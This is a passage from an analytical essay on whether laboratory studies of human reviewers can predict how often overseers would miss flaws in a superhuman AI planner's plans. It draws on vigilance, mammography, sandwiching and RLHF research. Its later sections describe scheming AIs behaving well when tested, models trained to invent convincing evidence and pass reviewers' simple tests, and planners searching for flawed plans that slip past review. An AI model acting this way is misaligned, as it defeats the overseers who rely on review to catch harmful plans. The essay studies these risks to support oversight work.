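Nobody knows how unskilled a non-expert should be to stand in for a future expert overseeing a superhuman planner. In the Python study, either the beginners or the advanced programmers could be the stand-ins, and that choice alone changes the forecast by 40 percentage points. A principled choice would require an estimate of how far the planner will be ahead of its reviewers, but no such planner exists to compare them with.

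Using an expert to mark the answers also substitutes the expert's judgment for the facts. For questions about a short story, as in Bowman's study, an answer key is nearly as good as the truth, but an expert marking a factory plan can only predict whether it will work. If the expert misses the same flaw as the reviewer, the study will record the reviewer's miss as a correct approval.

A much stronger model may behave differently from today's models even if it is not deceptive. Researchers could narrow this gap with task sandwiching, which tests their strongest model on a subject where experts more skilled than its supervisors are available. But no test can run for as long as the real job. If one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic, a test of 1,000 plans has about a 90% chance of containing none.

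### Planners that recognise a test

A capable AI may also work out that it is in a study. If it were secretly pursuing its own aims, which researchers call scheming, it would have a reason to act differently there. It could write sound plans whenever it suspected a test, making a weak review process appear to work, and save its harmful plans for real use.

More participants or longer sessions wouldn't fix this, because they would only show more precisely how the AI behaves when it thinks someone is testing it. Planting flaws avoids part of the problem, because the researchers decide what is wrong with each plan. But the detection rate then applies to flaws the researchers chose, and may not apply to the planner's own.

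A scheming AI would make review look safer than it is, so this worry supports the pessimists. But they can't use a study to work out how much to add to the miss rate, because an AI that hides its behaviour well looks the same in the study as one that isn't hiding anything.

Reviewers might therefore want evidence from outside the plan. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its contents or find out who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Detection studies mostly measure how well people evaluate outputs, since participants get a piece of work and judge it.

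A board reviewing a planner would probably know how developers had trained it and how its earlier plans had turned out. Very good information might let the board safely approve plans it could barely check, while misleading information might lead it to approve plans with flaws it could have found. A study that showed reviewers only the plans would measure the same detection rate in both cases.

Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence is harder to get for AI systems than for human colleagues. A researcher often has good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work. With an AI, people have to predict whether it will behave as well on work they can't check as on work they can. They can study its behaviour in many situations or try to inspect its internal workings, but a scheming AI could distort the behavioural evidence and perhaps some of the internal evidence too.

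He also argues that evidence about the process becomes more important as people get worse at judging outputs. If so, decisions about the most capable planners would depend least on the skill that detection studies measure.

### How laboratory effects fare in the field

In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (1999), Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman compared 38 laboratory effects with field effects on the same topics. The correlation was 0.73, and they concluded that laboratory results generalized well. In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), Gregory Mitchell repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The overall correlation was almost the same, but correlations varied a great deal between subfields.

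| Subfield | Pairs | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 2 of 71 |
| Personality psychology | 22 | 0.83 | 1 of 22 |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 21 of 80 |
| All, without one possible outlier | 216 | 0.71 | 30 of 215 |

For 14% of the effects, something that increased an outcome in the laboratory went with a decrease outside it, or the reverse. These changes of sign were most common among small effects, at 22.7%, compared with 6.1% for medium effects and 2.6% for large ones.

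A correlation shows whether larger laboratory effects tend to go with larger field effects, but not whether their sizes match. On average the sizes nearly matched, with a mean difference of only 0.01 against an average effect of 0.17, so laboratory studies had no general tendency to exaggerate or understate. But the standard deviation of the difference was 0.18. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, an average laboratory effect of 0.17 would correspond to a field effect between about −0.01 and 0.35 in two cases out of three. This is a problem for both pessimists and optimists, because there is no general correction to apply and the error in any one case can be as large as the effect.

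Laboratory studies in industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work, had the best record of predicting field results, but that record may not extend to the review of AI plans. Within the subfield, laboratory studies of performance evaluation predicted field results less well than studies of other topics, and evaluating performance is probably the closest human equivalent of judging an AI's work.

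Mitchell's figures may also overstate how well a miss rate would transfer. The pairs compare effects, such as how strongly one thing influences another. A miss rate is a level, which a study can get badly wrong even when it gets the effect right.

Breast screening provides some direct evidence about levels of performance. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in the laboratory that they had already read in the clinic. Only the setting had changed, and the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. This result favors the optimists, but it gives little basis for deciding how far to adjust a rate for programmers, let alone for people reviewing a superhuman planner.

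### The dispute over vigilance

A long-running argument about laboratory studies of detection concerns vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

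In Mackworth's laboratory version, people watched a clock hand move in steps and reported when it jumped two steps at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, from the National Academies Press, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found a similar fall, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

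By the 1980s, human-factors researchers were arguing about whether the laboratory findings applied to ordinary jobs. Robert Mackie questioned whether the research was ready to support workplace countermeasures, because many laboratory tasks bore little resemblance to real ones. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, was more willing to apply it and was among those who warned that automation could leave operators with overwhelming monitoring duties.

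The laboratory evidence couldn't settle the matter, partly because the results varied with the task. In one experiment, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they still missed many signals. A job can therefore have a serious problem with missed signals without a vigilance decrement.

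In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database and only four from real work. A brief wartime report on radar operators found a decrement. A later study of 16 radar operators and a study of airport baggage screeners found none. In Norway, 148 radiologists found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on.

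Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then examined the work of 360 experts who had read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts' cancer detection didn't measurably change as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also got faster, from about 74 seconds per woman to 55.

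The early cases in a session might have differed from the late ones. To check, the researchers used sessions that two experts had read in opposite orders. Both experts called back fewer women as they went on.

Mackie's doubts look justified for breast screening. The laboratory findings had already shaped rules, such as a break every 10 to 15 minutes for people who examine cervical samples. A similar rule could do harm in breast screening, because experts call back more women just after a break. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the two rates is 28,400 extra recalls. The laboratory finding did hold for some jobs, since the wartime observers really did miss submarines, but people applied it to jobs where it did not hold.

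### Supporting causes

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright explain this kind of failure in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). A cause usually needs other conditions to have its effect. A spark, for example, starts a fire only if there is fuel and oxygen. An experiment shows what the cause did where those conditions were present, so anyone who wants to apply the result elsewhere has to know what the conditions were and whether the new setting has them.

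They put this in terms of a simple equation:

Yᵢ = βᵢTᵢ + the contributions of other causes

A randomised experiment estimates a treatment's average effect over the cases in the study. The effect in each case depends on the supporting causes, so the average can change when the mix of cases does, even if the experiment was perfect.

Suppose an hour of continuous watching lowers detection by 20 percentage points when a machine sets the pace and has no effect when the watcher sets it. A laboratory experiment in which the machine always sets the pace will show a loss of 20 points, but a workplace where the machine sets the pace a tenth of the time will have an average loss of 2. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 people would measure the 20-point loss more precisely without making it a better forecast for the workplace.

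Medicine has the same difficulty. *When randomization is not enough* uses Cartwright's ideas to discuss why trials of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, have reached different conclusions. The drugs reliably reduce the heart's demand for oxygen, but whether patients benefit depends on the population and the health system.

For vigilance, researchers know a fair amount about the supporting causes. According to MITRE's *The Watching*, the decrement found in wartime studies was greatest when signals were brief, rare, faint and simple. A mammogram also rarely shows cancer, but the image stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues add that readers can choose when to take breaks and may care more about finding a cancer than a volunteer cares about watching a clock hand. They also cite a study of 22 baggage screeners who showed little decrement at a low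 or medium workload but a clearer one at a high workload. That result fits the idea that time pressure is one of the supporting causes.

With such a list, people can make a reasoned guess about a new case. A written plan doesn't vanish after a second, and a board could probably choose its own pace, so the vigilance decrement may be a minor problem for reviewers of superhuman planners. It would be a bigger problem if the board had to approve a plan every two minutes.

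The good results from breast screening also depend on supporting causes. Each expert in the English programme had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and they were looking for a disease whose appearance doctors had studied for decades. Nobody will have comparable experience with the flaws of a new superhuman planner. The screening results are therefore no safer a guide than the clock test until someone works out which of the programme's advantages the board would share.

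For most findings about people checking AI, researchers know far fewer of the supporting causes. Participants in the Python study often missed defects when the visible checks passed. This result may depend on their learned trust in such checks, the short session, or a factor that nobody has thought to vary.

### What can still carry over

Defenders of laboratory work can accept much of this if, like Kessler and Vesterlund, they expect only the direction of a result to carry over. Mitchell's comparison gives this view some support, since 86% of the effects, and about 97% of the large ones, had the same direction in the field.

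Vigilance research also supports this case. In laboratory studies, false alarms usually fall along with detections over time. In many of these studies, the watchers' d' doesn't change, but they require stronger evidence before reporting a signal. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found the same pattern among mammogram readers, whose threshold for calling a woman back became stricter without a matching change in d'. The mechanism found in the laboratory was real, but the laboratory results wrongly predicted how much harm it would do.

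The effect on cancer detection differed even between two countries' screening programmes. Norwegian readers called back fewer healthy women as a session went on, as English readers did, but they also found about 5% fewer cancers over their first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the two programmes may use different thresholds, so that a similar shift leads readers to miss more cancers in one than in the other. Differences between the women screened could also explain part of the gap.

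Reviewers who do better on a test sometimes also do better in real work. People who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service take an annual test on a fixed set of images. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the test scores of 447 readers with three years of their real work. Readers who did well at finding cancers in practice had higher scores than readers who did poorly both at finding cancers and at avoiding false alarms. The test can help to identify weak readers even if they miss cancers at a different rate in the clinic.

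All of this allows forecasts that compare one arrangement with another. One could predict, for example, that a committee with more relevant knowledge will miss fewer flaws in a given planner's plans than a committee with less, or that reviewers will demand stronger evidence to reject a plan later in a session than earlier. These forecasts are most trustworthy when the laboratory effect is large and the forecaster knows why it occurs.

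A laboratory result can also show that something is possible. The Python study shows that reviewers who are allowed to run tests can still miss the flaw, and this conclusion doesn't require generalising the 39%.

Comparisons of this kind don't settle the dispute between pessimists and optimists. Pessimists could be right that subtler flaws increase misses, and optimists could also be right that more time and expertise reduce them. All of these factors would change at once in the move from a laboratory to a superhuman planner. Predicting the overall result therefore requires knowing the size of each effect, and effect sizes transfer poorly from the laboratory.

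A developer choosing between two review procedures may need to know only which one misses fewer errors. To decide whether to use the planner at all, the developer needs the miss rate itself, because a new procedure could lower the rate and still leave it too high for a planner that will submit 1,000 plans.

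## How much reviewers know compared with the system they check

Most participants in detection studies know less about the material than specialists do. Optimists conclude that specialists would catch more errors. Pessimists reply that specialists reviewing a superhuman planner would be much like novices reviewing today's AI, since in both cases the system is better at the task than the reviewer. Whether results from novices apply to experts therefore depends on whether reviewers fail because they lack expertise or because the system is better at the task than they are, however expert they may be.

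### An AI between novices and experts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to study how people could supervise superhuman systems before such systems exist. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than most people but worse than specialists. In Cotra's example, which Bowman and colleagues retell, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. They can prompt it or train it further, but they can't ask a doctor or read the medical literature. They keep adjusting the model until they are satisfied, and then doctors judge the result. If the doctors find bad advice, the researchers know the method failed and can try another. The aim is to find a method that works the first time without any doctors, because no one could check a superhuman system's work as the doctors do here.

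In the relaxed version that Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022, participants could only chat with the model. The study used questions about long stories and four-choice exam questions from MMLU, which range from school to professional level.

| Share of questions right | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
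| Skilled people, earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone on both tasks. That was encouraging, although the averages come from four people per task and a model much weaker than today's. The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, but 81% of those answers were right.

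Participants said cross-examining the model helped. They asked it for single facts before asking for an answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim. If this explains the gain, it is good news for oversight, because a reviewer who can find errors by asking questions doesn't need to know the answer beforehand.

### Answer what you know, defer on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found a less encouraging pattern. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best on questions where they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model found the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may often have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others.

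This evidence is indirect. People probably ask more about harder questions, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if the conversations helped. On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy. Participants could check the model against the story on those questions, and some did so by asking it for a quotation and then looking for it in the text.

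Still, the simple strategy could produce a large gain without anyone spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning. Suppose reviewers know 30% of the answers and defer on the rest, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the reviewers know the answer. The team's score is then

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72

which is better than either could do alone. The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the result on the exam questions. People who score 57% with four choices might know 43% of the answers and guess the others. When asked directly, the model was right 57% of the time. If people had deferred to it on everything they didn't know, they would have scored about 76%, and they actually scored 75%. The match doesn't prove that they worked this way, but it means that the result needs no cross-examination to explain it. For the story questions the calculation gives 72%, five points less than people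 achieved.

Now suppose the model improves until it is right 90% of the time. The team scores 93% if what the reviewers know is still unrelated to what the model gets wrong. But the model may have improved by learning what people already knew. If the reviewers know nothing about the questions it still gets wrong, the team scores 90%, the same as the model alone.

| Model alone | Model errors that reviewers know enough to catch | Team |
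|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 72% |
| 90% | 30% | 93% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 90% | None | 90% |

In the first two rows of the table, reviewers catch the same share of errors, but their contribution falls from 12 points to 3 because the better model makes fewer errors. So a team that barely outperforms its AI may still catch as large a share of errors as it did with a weaker model. That share falls only if the remaining errors are in areas where people know less.

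The calculation also assumes that reviewers are never wrong when they feel sure of an answer. Suppose they feel sure of a wrong answer on a further 5% of questions and overrule the model there. With the weaker model, the team still scores 69%, nine points more than the model alone. With the stronger one, it scores 88.5%, which is less than the model alone. Once the model is right more than about 86% of the time, reviewers lower accuracy even if they work exactly as before.

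### What twenty minutes of research added

To see what people could do without prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants would be able to answer. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an artificial language), and each had two possible answers.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people from an online recruitment site each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Before talking to it they got 55% right, little better than guessing, while the model alone got 75%. People who only chatted with the model ended up at 69%, significantly below its score. Others also read arguments the model had written for both answers, and their score of 73% did not differ significantly from the model's.

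Cross-examination did work for some of them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, examined 72 conversations that led to the right answer even though the model had chosen the wrong one when asked directly. In 20, the model had simply switched to the right answer. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. But a model that deceives competently, or is consistently wrong, would not reveal its errors in this way.

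Participants in the main study had far more time. The study used open consultancy, a baseline in which the reviewer sees the answer the AI prefers and its argument for that answer. The AI was GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. The 106 participants, all freelancers in Britain, each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online, without any other AI. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look into when checking its answer.

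The group with the list got 73% right, and the group without it got 74%. Accepting every answer without checking would have scored 75% and taken about 16 fewer hours.

Participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answers during their research, even when those answers were wrong. Many seem to have treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote that they had found nothing that disputed the AI, so it had to be correct. Participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer also grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

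The research had some value, because people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Their scores are consistent with a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and a participant who finished with 74% had about 35.5 right. On average, then, people must have rejected slightly more good answers than they caught bad ones. For example, they might have caught 3 of the 12 bad answers and rejected 3.5 of the 36 good ones, which would be a detection rate of 25%, a false alarm rate of 10% and a d' of about 0.6. Such a reviewer adds nothing if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but is useful if accepting a bad plan is a hundred times worse than losing a good one.

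Recchia and colleagues also gave the questions to ten people who could search the web but saw no AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and another scored 50%. People who saw GPT-4's answers mostly scored close to GPT-4. Its answers may have held back the best researchers while helping the weakest, but we can't be sure because the group of ten was small and not randomly assigned.

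Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods on two-choice questions, and they say the results are little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. Bias might be weaker with expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, specialists thought only 39% of the suggestions in its list were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

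Recchia and colleagues want researchers to compare new oversight methods with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers. Many earlier studies told an AI to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it scored only 50%. In open consultancy, a judge who always agrees scores as well as the AI does, which is much harder to beat. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which another method had beaten open consultancy. Open consultancy is also closer to plan review, because a planner that submits a plan has already shown the reviewers what it prefers.

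### Reviewers with relevant training

If novices fail mainly because they lack training, people with the right training should do much better. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and said how much they agreed with each. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones that differed from the originals by at least two points on a five-point scale. They counted 26 of these as valid planted flaws.

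The experts caught 44% of the false scores, with a false alarm rate of 10%, for a d' of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. This is a modest result, given that the experts had already watched and scored the same videos and that Dong and colleagues had removed planted flaws that required knowledge from outside the video.

One real error did require outside knowledge. A biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI judge pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video. Their expertise was in teaching, so they were novices at judging this error, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The study is small, and a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments set the reference scores, so the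 exact percentages are uncertain.

The match between training and task is closer for doctors listening to heart sounds. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which 48 physicians classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers counted 18 final-year medical students as physicians; the other participants were 19 doctors still in specialist training and 11 experienced doctors. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers controlled its advice and made it worse in each block of ten recordings.

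| Block | AI's advice right | Physicians right with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 81% |
| Second | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| Third | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| Last | 0% | 58% |

The physicians would have done better to accept all the advice in the first block and ignore it in the later ones. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers could measure their unaided accuracy, which stayed about the same throughout. These physicians had knowledge that the failing AI lacked, but they didn't always rely on it. Their confidence in their own judgement fell before their trust in the AI did.

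The AI mislabeled all ten recordings in the last block. Each recording had only two possible labels, so every correct answer there was a caught error, and the physicians caught 58% of them. Those who had committed to an answer first caught 52%, compared with 65% for the others. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

Schlicker and colleagues found that professional experience made no difference to these results, but with only 11 experienced doctors in the sample, they could have missed a moderate benefit. The trial also provides little evidence about slower or subtler failures, because the AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings. In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, which gave participants an extra clue that something was wrong.

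### Expertise or the capability gap

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing their detection rates can't separate the effects of expertise from those of the capability gap. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) offers a better comparison by pooling 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

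People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Whether the participants were doctors, students or online workers made no significant difference, though results varied so widely that expertise could still have an effect in some settings.

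Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same pool of participants on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People's skill relative to the AI differed between the two tasks in this study, though nobody became an expert in between. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. The tasks differed in other ways too, but research on matching photographs of faces is consistent with the discouraging half of the result. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier experiments in which people had AI help, and people did not surpass the AI's own accuracy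 in any of them.

Optimists can answer that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's figures. The typical study was a single session of 30 judgements in which participants never found out whether they had been right. When participants had explanations from the AI but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When participants had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better, by 0.30, although the true figure could be zero. No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

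Feedback also may not teach the skill that reviewers of a superhuman planner would need. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had judgement-by-judgement data, people learned to follow the AI more closely when it was the better performer and they had useful signals to learn from. This raises accuracy, but it doesn't help reviewers find the few cases in which a usually superior system is wrong.

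The capability gap between reviewer and system seems to matter more than the reviewer's expertise itself. Training helps a reviewer catch a flaw if it covers that flaw, as it did for the advanced programmers in the Python study, but it helps much less if it taught nothing beyond the system's own knowledge. So credentials alone are a weak reason to expect that experts reviewing a superhuman planner will miss fewer flaws than novices miss today.

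Experts could still be useful, because a planner can be better than every expert overall and still not know something that one of them knows. Whoever appoints the board for the battery factory should therefore look for people with information the planner lacks, such as an engineer who knows that a supplier's delivery dates are never reliable. Given the physicians' results, the engineer must also be willing to trust that knowledge when a planner with a much better record disagrees.

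## Ordinary mistakes and errors shaped to pass review

An engineer who knows that a supplier delivers late can catch a factory plan that depends on that supplier, if the plan shows the dependence. If developers trained the planner on the board's past verdicts, its plans may have come to omit such details, even though nobody intended it. Detection rates therefore depend on how the errors arose as well as on what the reviewers know.

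A natural error is a mistake a system makes without any pressure to hide it. Bowman's participants faced natural errors from a chatbot that got some questions wrong. Planted flaws include the silent defects in the Python study, the false scores that the teachers checked, and the bad advice about heart sounds that the physicians received. An optimised error is a flaw that survives because training or search favours outputs that reviewers approve.

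Some studies mix ordinary mistakes with errors shaped to pass review. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 partly on human ratings, so some of its wrong answers in Recchia's experiment may be the sort that raters let through, even though they look like ordinary mistakes. When researchers tell an AI to argue for a wrong answer, they choose the error and the AI tries to make it persuasive. People who write flawed work on purpose also mix the two kinds.

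### How approval can favour convincing errors

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) favours the flaws that raters overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could happen. Developers want correct answers, but checking correctness properly is too expensive at scale, so they collect verdicts from people with limited time and train an automatic judge, called a reward model, to imitate those verdicts. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will probably score it highly too, and training will make it more common.

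A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. On questions it can't answer correctly, an AI gives a clumsy wrong answer 90% of the time and a polished one 10%. Reviewers approve 30% of the clumsy answers and 70% of the polished ones. After each round, developers train the AI to give the two kinds in the proportions found among the approved answers.

| Rounds of training | Polished share of wrong answers | Wrong answers that reviewers miss |
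|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 34% |
| 1 | 21% | 38% |
| 3 | 59% | 53% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |

By the end there are more polished answers, but they are no more convincing than before, and the reviewers are as good as they were at the start.

The same process favours correct answers if the AI can find them and reviewers approve them more often than polished wrong ones. It does the most harm when the AI can't find the right answer or reviewers can't tell it from a polished wrong one.

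### Misses before and after training

Wen and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of this effect, using human reviewers. They trained one small language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs for difficult coding problems. Reviewers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

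The 35 reviewers on the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question, which was not enough time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The ten programming reviewers were students experienced in Python. They had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers missed the errors much more often afterward.

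| Task | Misses before | Misses after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% reported in the abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, misses rose by about 60% in both cases.

With the reward model built for the reading task, the share of the reviewers' verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. About half of the model's answers were right, so random guessing would have been wrong about half the time, and a shift in the reviewers' threshold for accepting answers couldn't alone have made them do worse than that. They also didn't put in less effort, at least on the programming task, where they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more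 tests.

After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Training rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Its programs also became harder to read. In one example, the program it wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and reviewers could easily find the fault. The program it wrote after training passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the reviewers wrote.

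When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, misses rose far less. They also tested a tool that reads a model's internal activity. The tool had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. A safeguard that catches planted flaws may therefore fail on errors shaped to pass review.

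### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the code behind the study. The training software had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens, so 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When they reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

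They then repaired the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward and accuracy still didn't move in opposite directions. The cuts alone therefore don't explain the original result.

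The critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The software had also cut about a third of the programming prompts, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique that includes the original team's reply, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect. The original team defends the cuts as common in popular training software and says that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long source.

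Wen's human reviewers had the full passage, so the study still shows how they handled those outputs. The critique mainly casts doubt on whether ordinary training would often produce such outputs. Part of the disputed setup looks realistic for a superhuman planner, because reviewers may well lack what they need to tell a good plan from a bad one. But the planner could often find a plan that works, whereas Wen's reading model rarely had enough information to find the right answer.

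Later work supports the direction of the effect, though it measured other things. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction. The rate of deceptive positive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

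*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, which tested 19 models on 76,977 real people. It found that additional training could make models up to 51% more persuasive, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that this doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. A model that makes more claims may run out of reliable facts. Another limitation is that the study measured changes of opinion, and people can change their minds without missing an error.

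### Ten tries against a model of the reviewer

Searching for a plan that reviewers will approve can have the same effect as training. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of flawed plans at random, and a planner can try ten independent flawed versions against a model that predicts the reviewers' verdicts perfectly. The chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The planner can submit that version, so a miss rate of 20% turns into one of 89%.

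In practice the versions won't be independent. If ten versions of a factory plan all use the same unreliable supplier, a reviewer who spots that flaw in one will probably spot it in all of them. Getting a flawed plan past review may also be much harder on some projects than on others.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied the same arithmetic for AI systems that attempt mathematics problems many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula fitted individual problems well, but the average success rate across all problems rose much more slowly with k, because the models had almost no chance of solving some of them.

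The table applies this to plan review. In every row, reviewers miss 20% of flawed plans when the planner makes one attempt per project.

| How the chance of a miss varies | 1 version | 10 versions | 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every version, independently | 0.20 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |
| 2% on half of the projects, 38% on the other half | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Reviewers miss every version on a fifth of the projects, none on the rest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

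So a measured rate of 20% could mean either that review gives almost no protection against search or that search makes no difference. To find out which, researchers would have to show the same reviewers several flawed versions of each plan, but most detection studies report only an average.

A planner's model of the reviewers will also make mistakes. Suppose reviewers would miss 20% of the flawed versions of a plan, and the model correctly predicts 80% of the misses and 80% of the catches. Only half of the versions predicted to pass would then pass. With ten independent versions to choose from, the planner would get a flawed plan through about 49% of the time, and more versions could never raise this above 50%.

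However, a rough imitation of a reviewer may be easy to build. In Wen's programming study, the two simplest tests for each problem predicted people's verdicts almost as well as another person did (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63 between two people).

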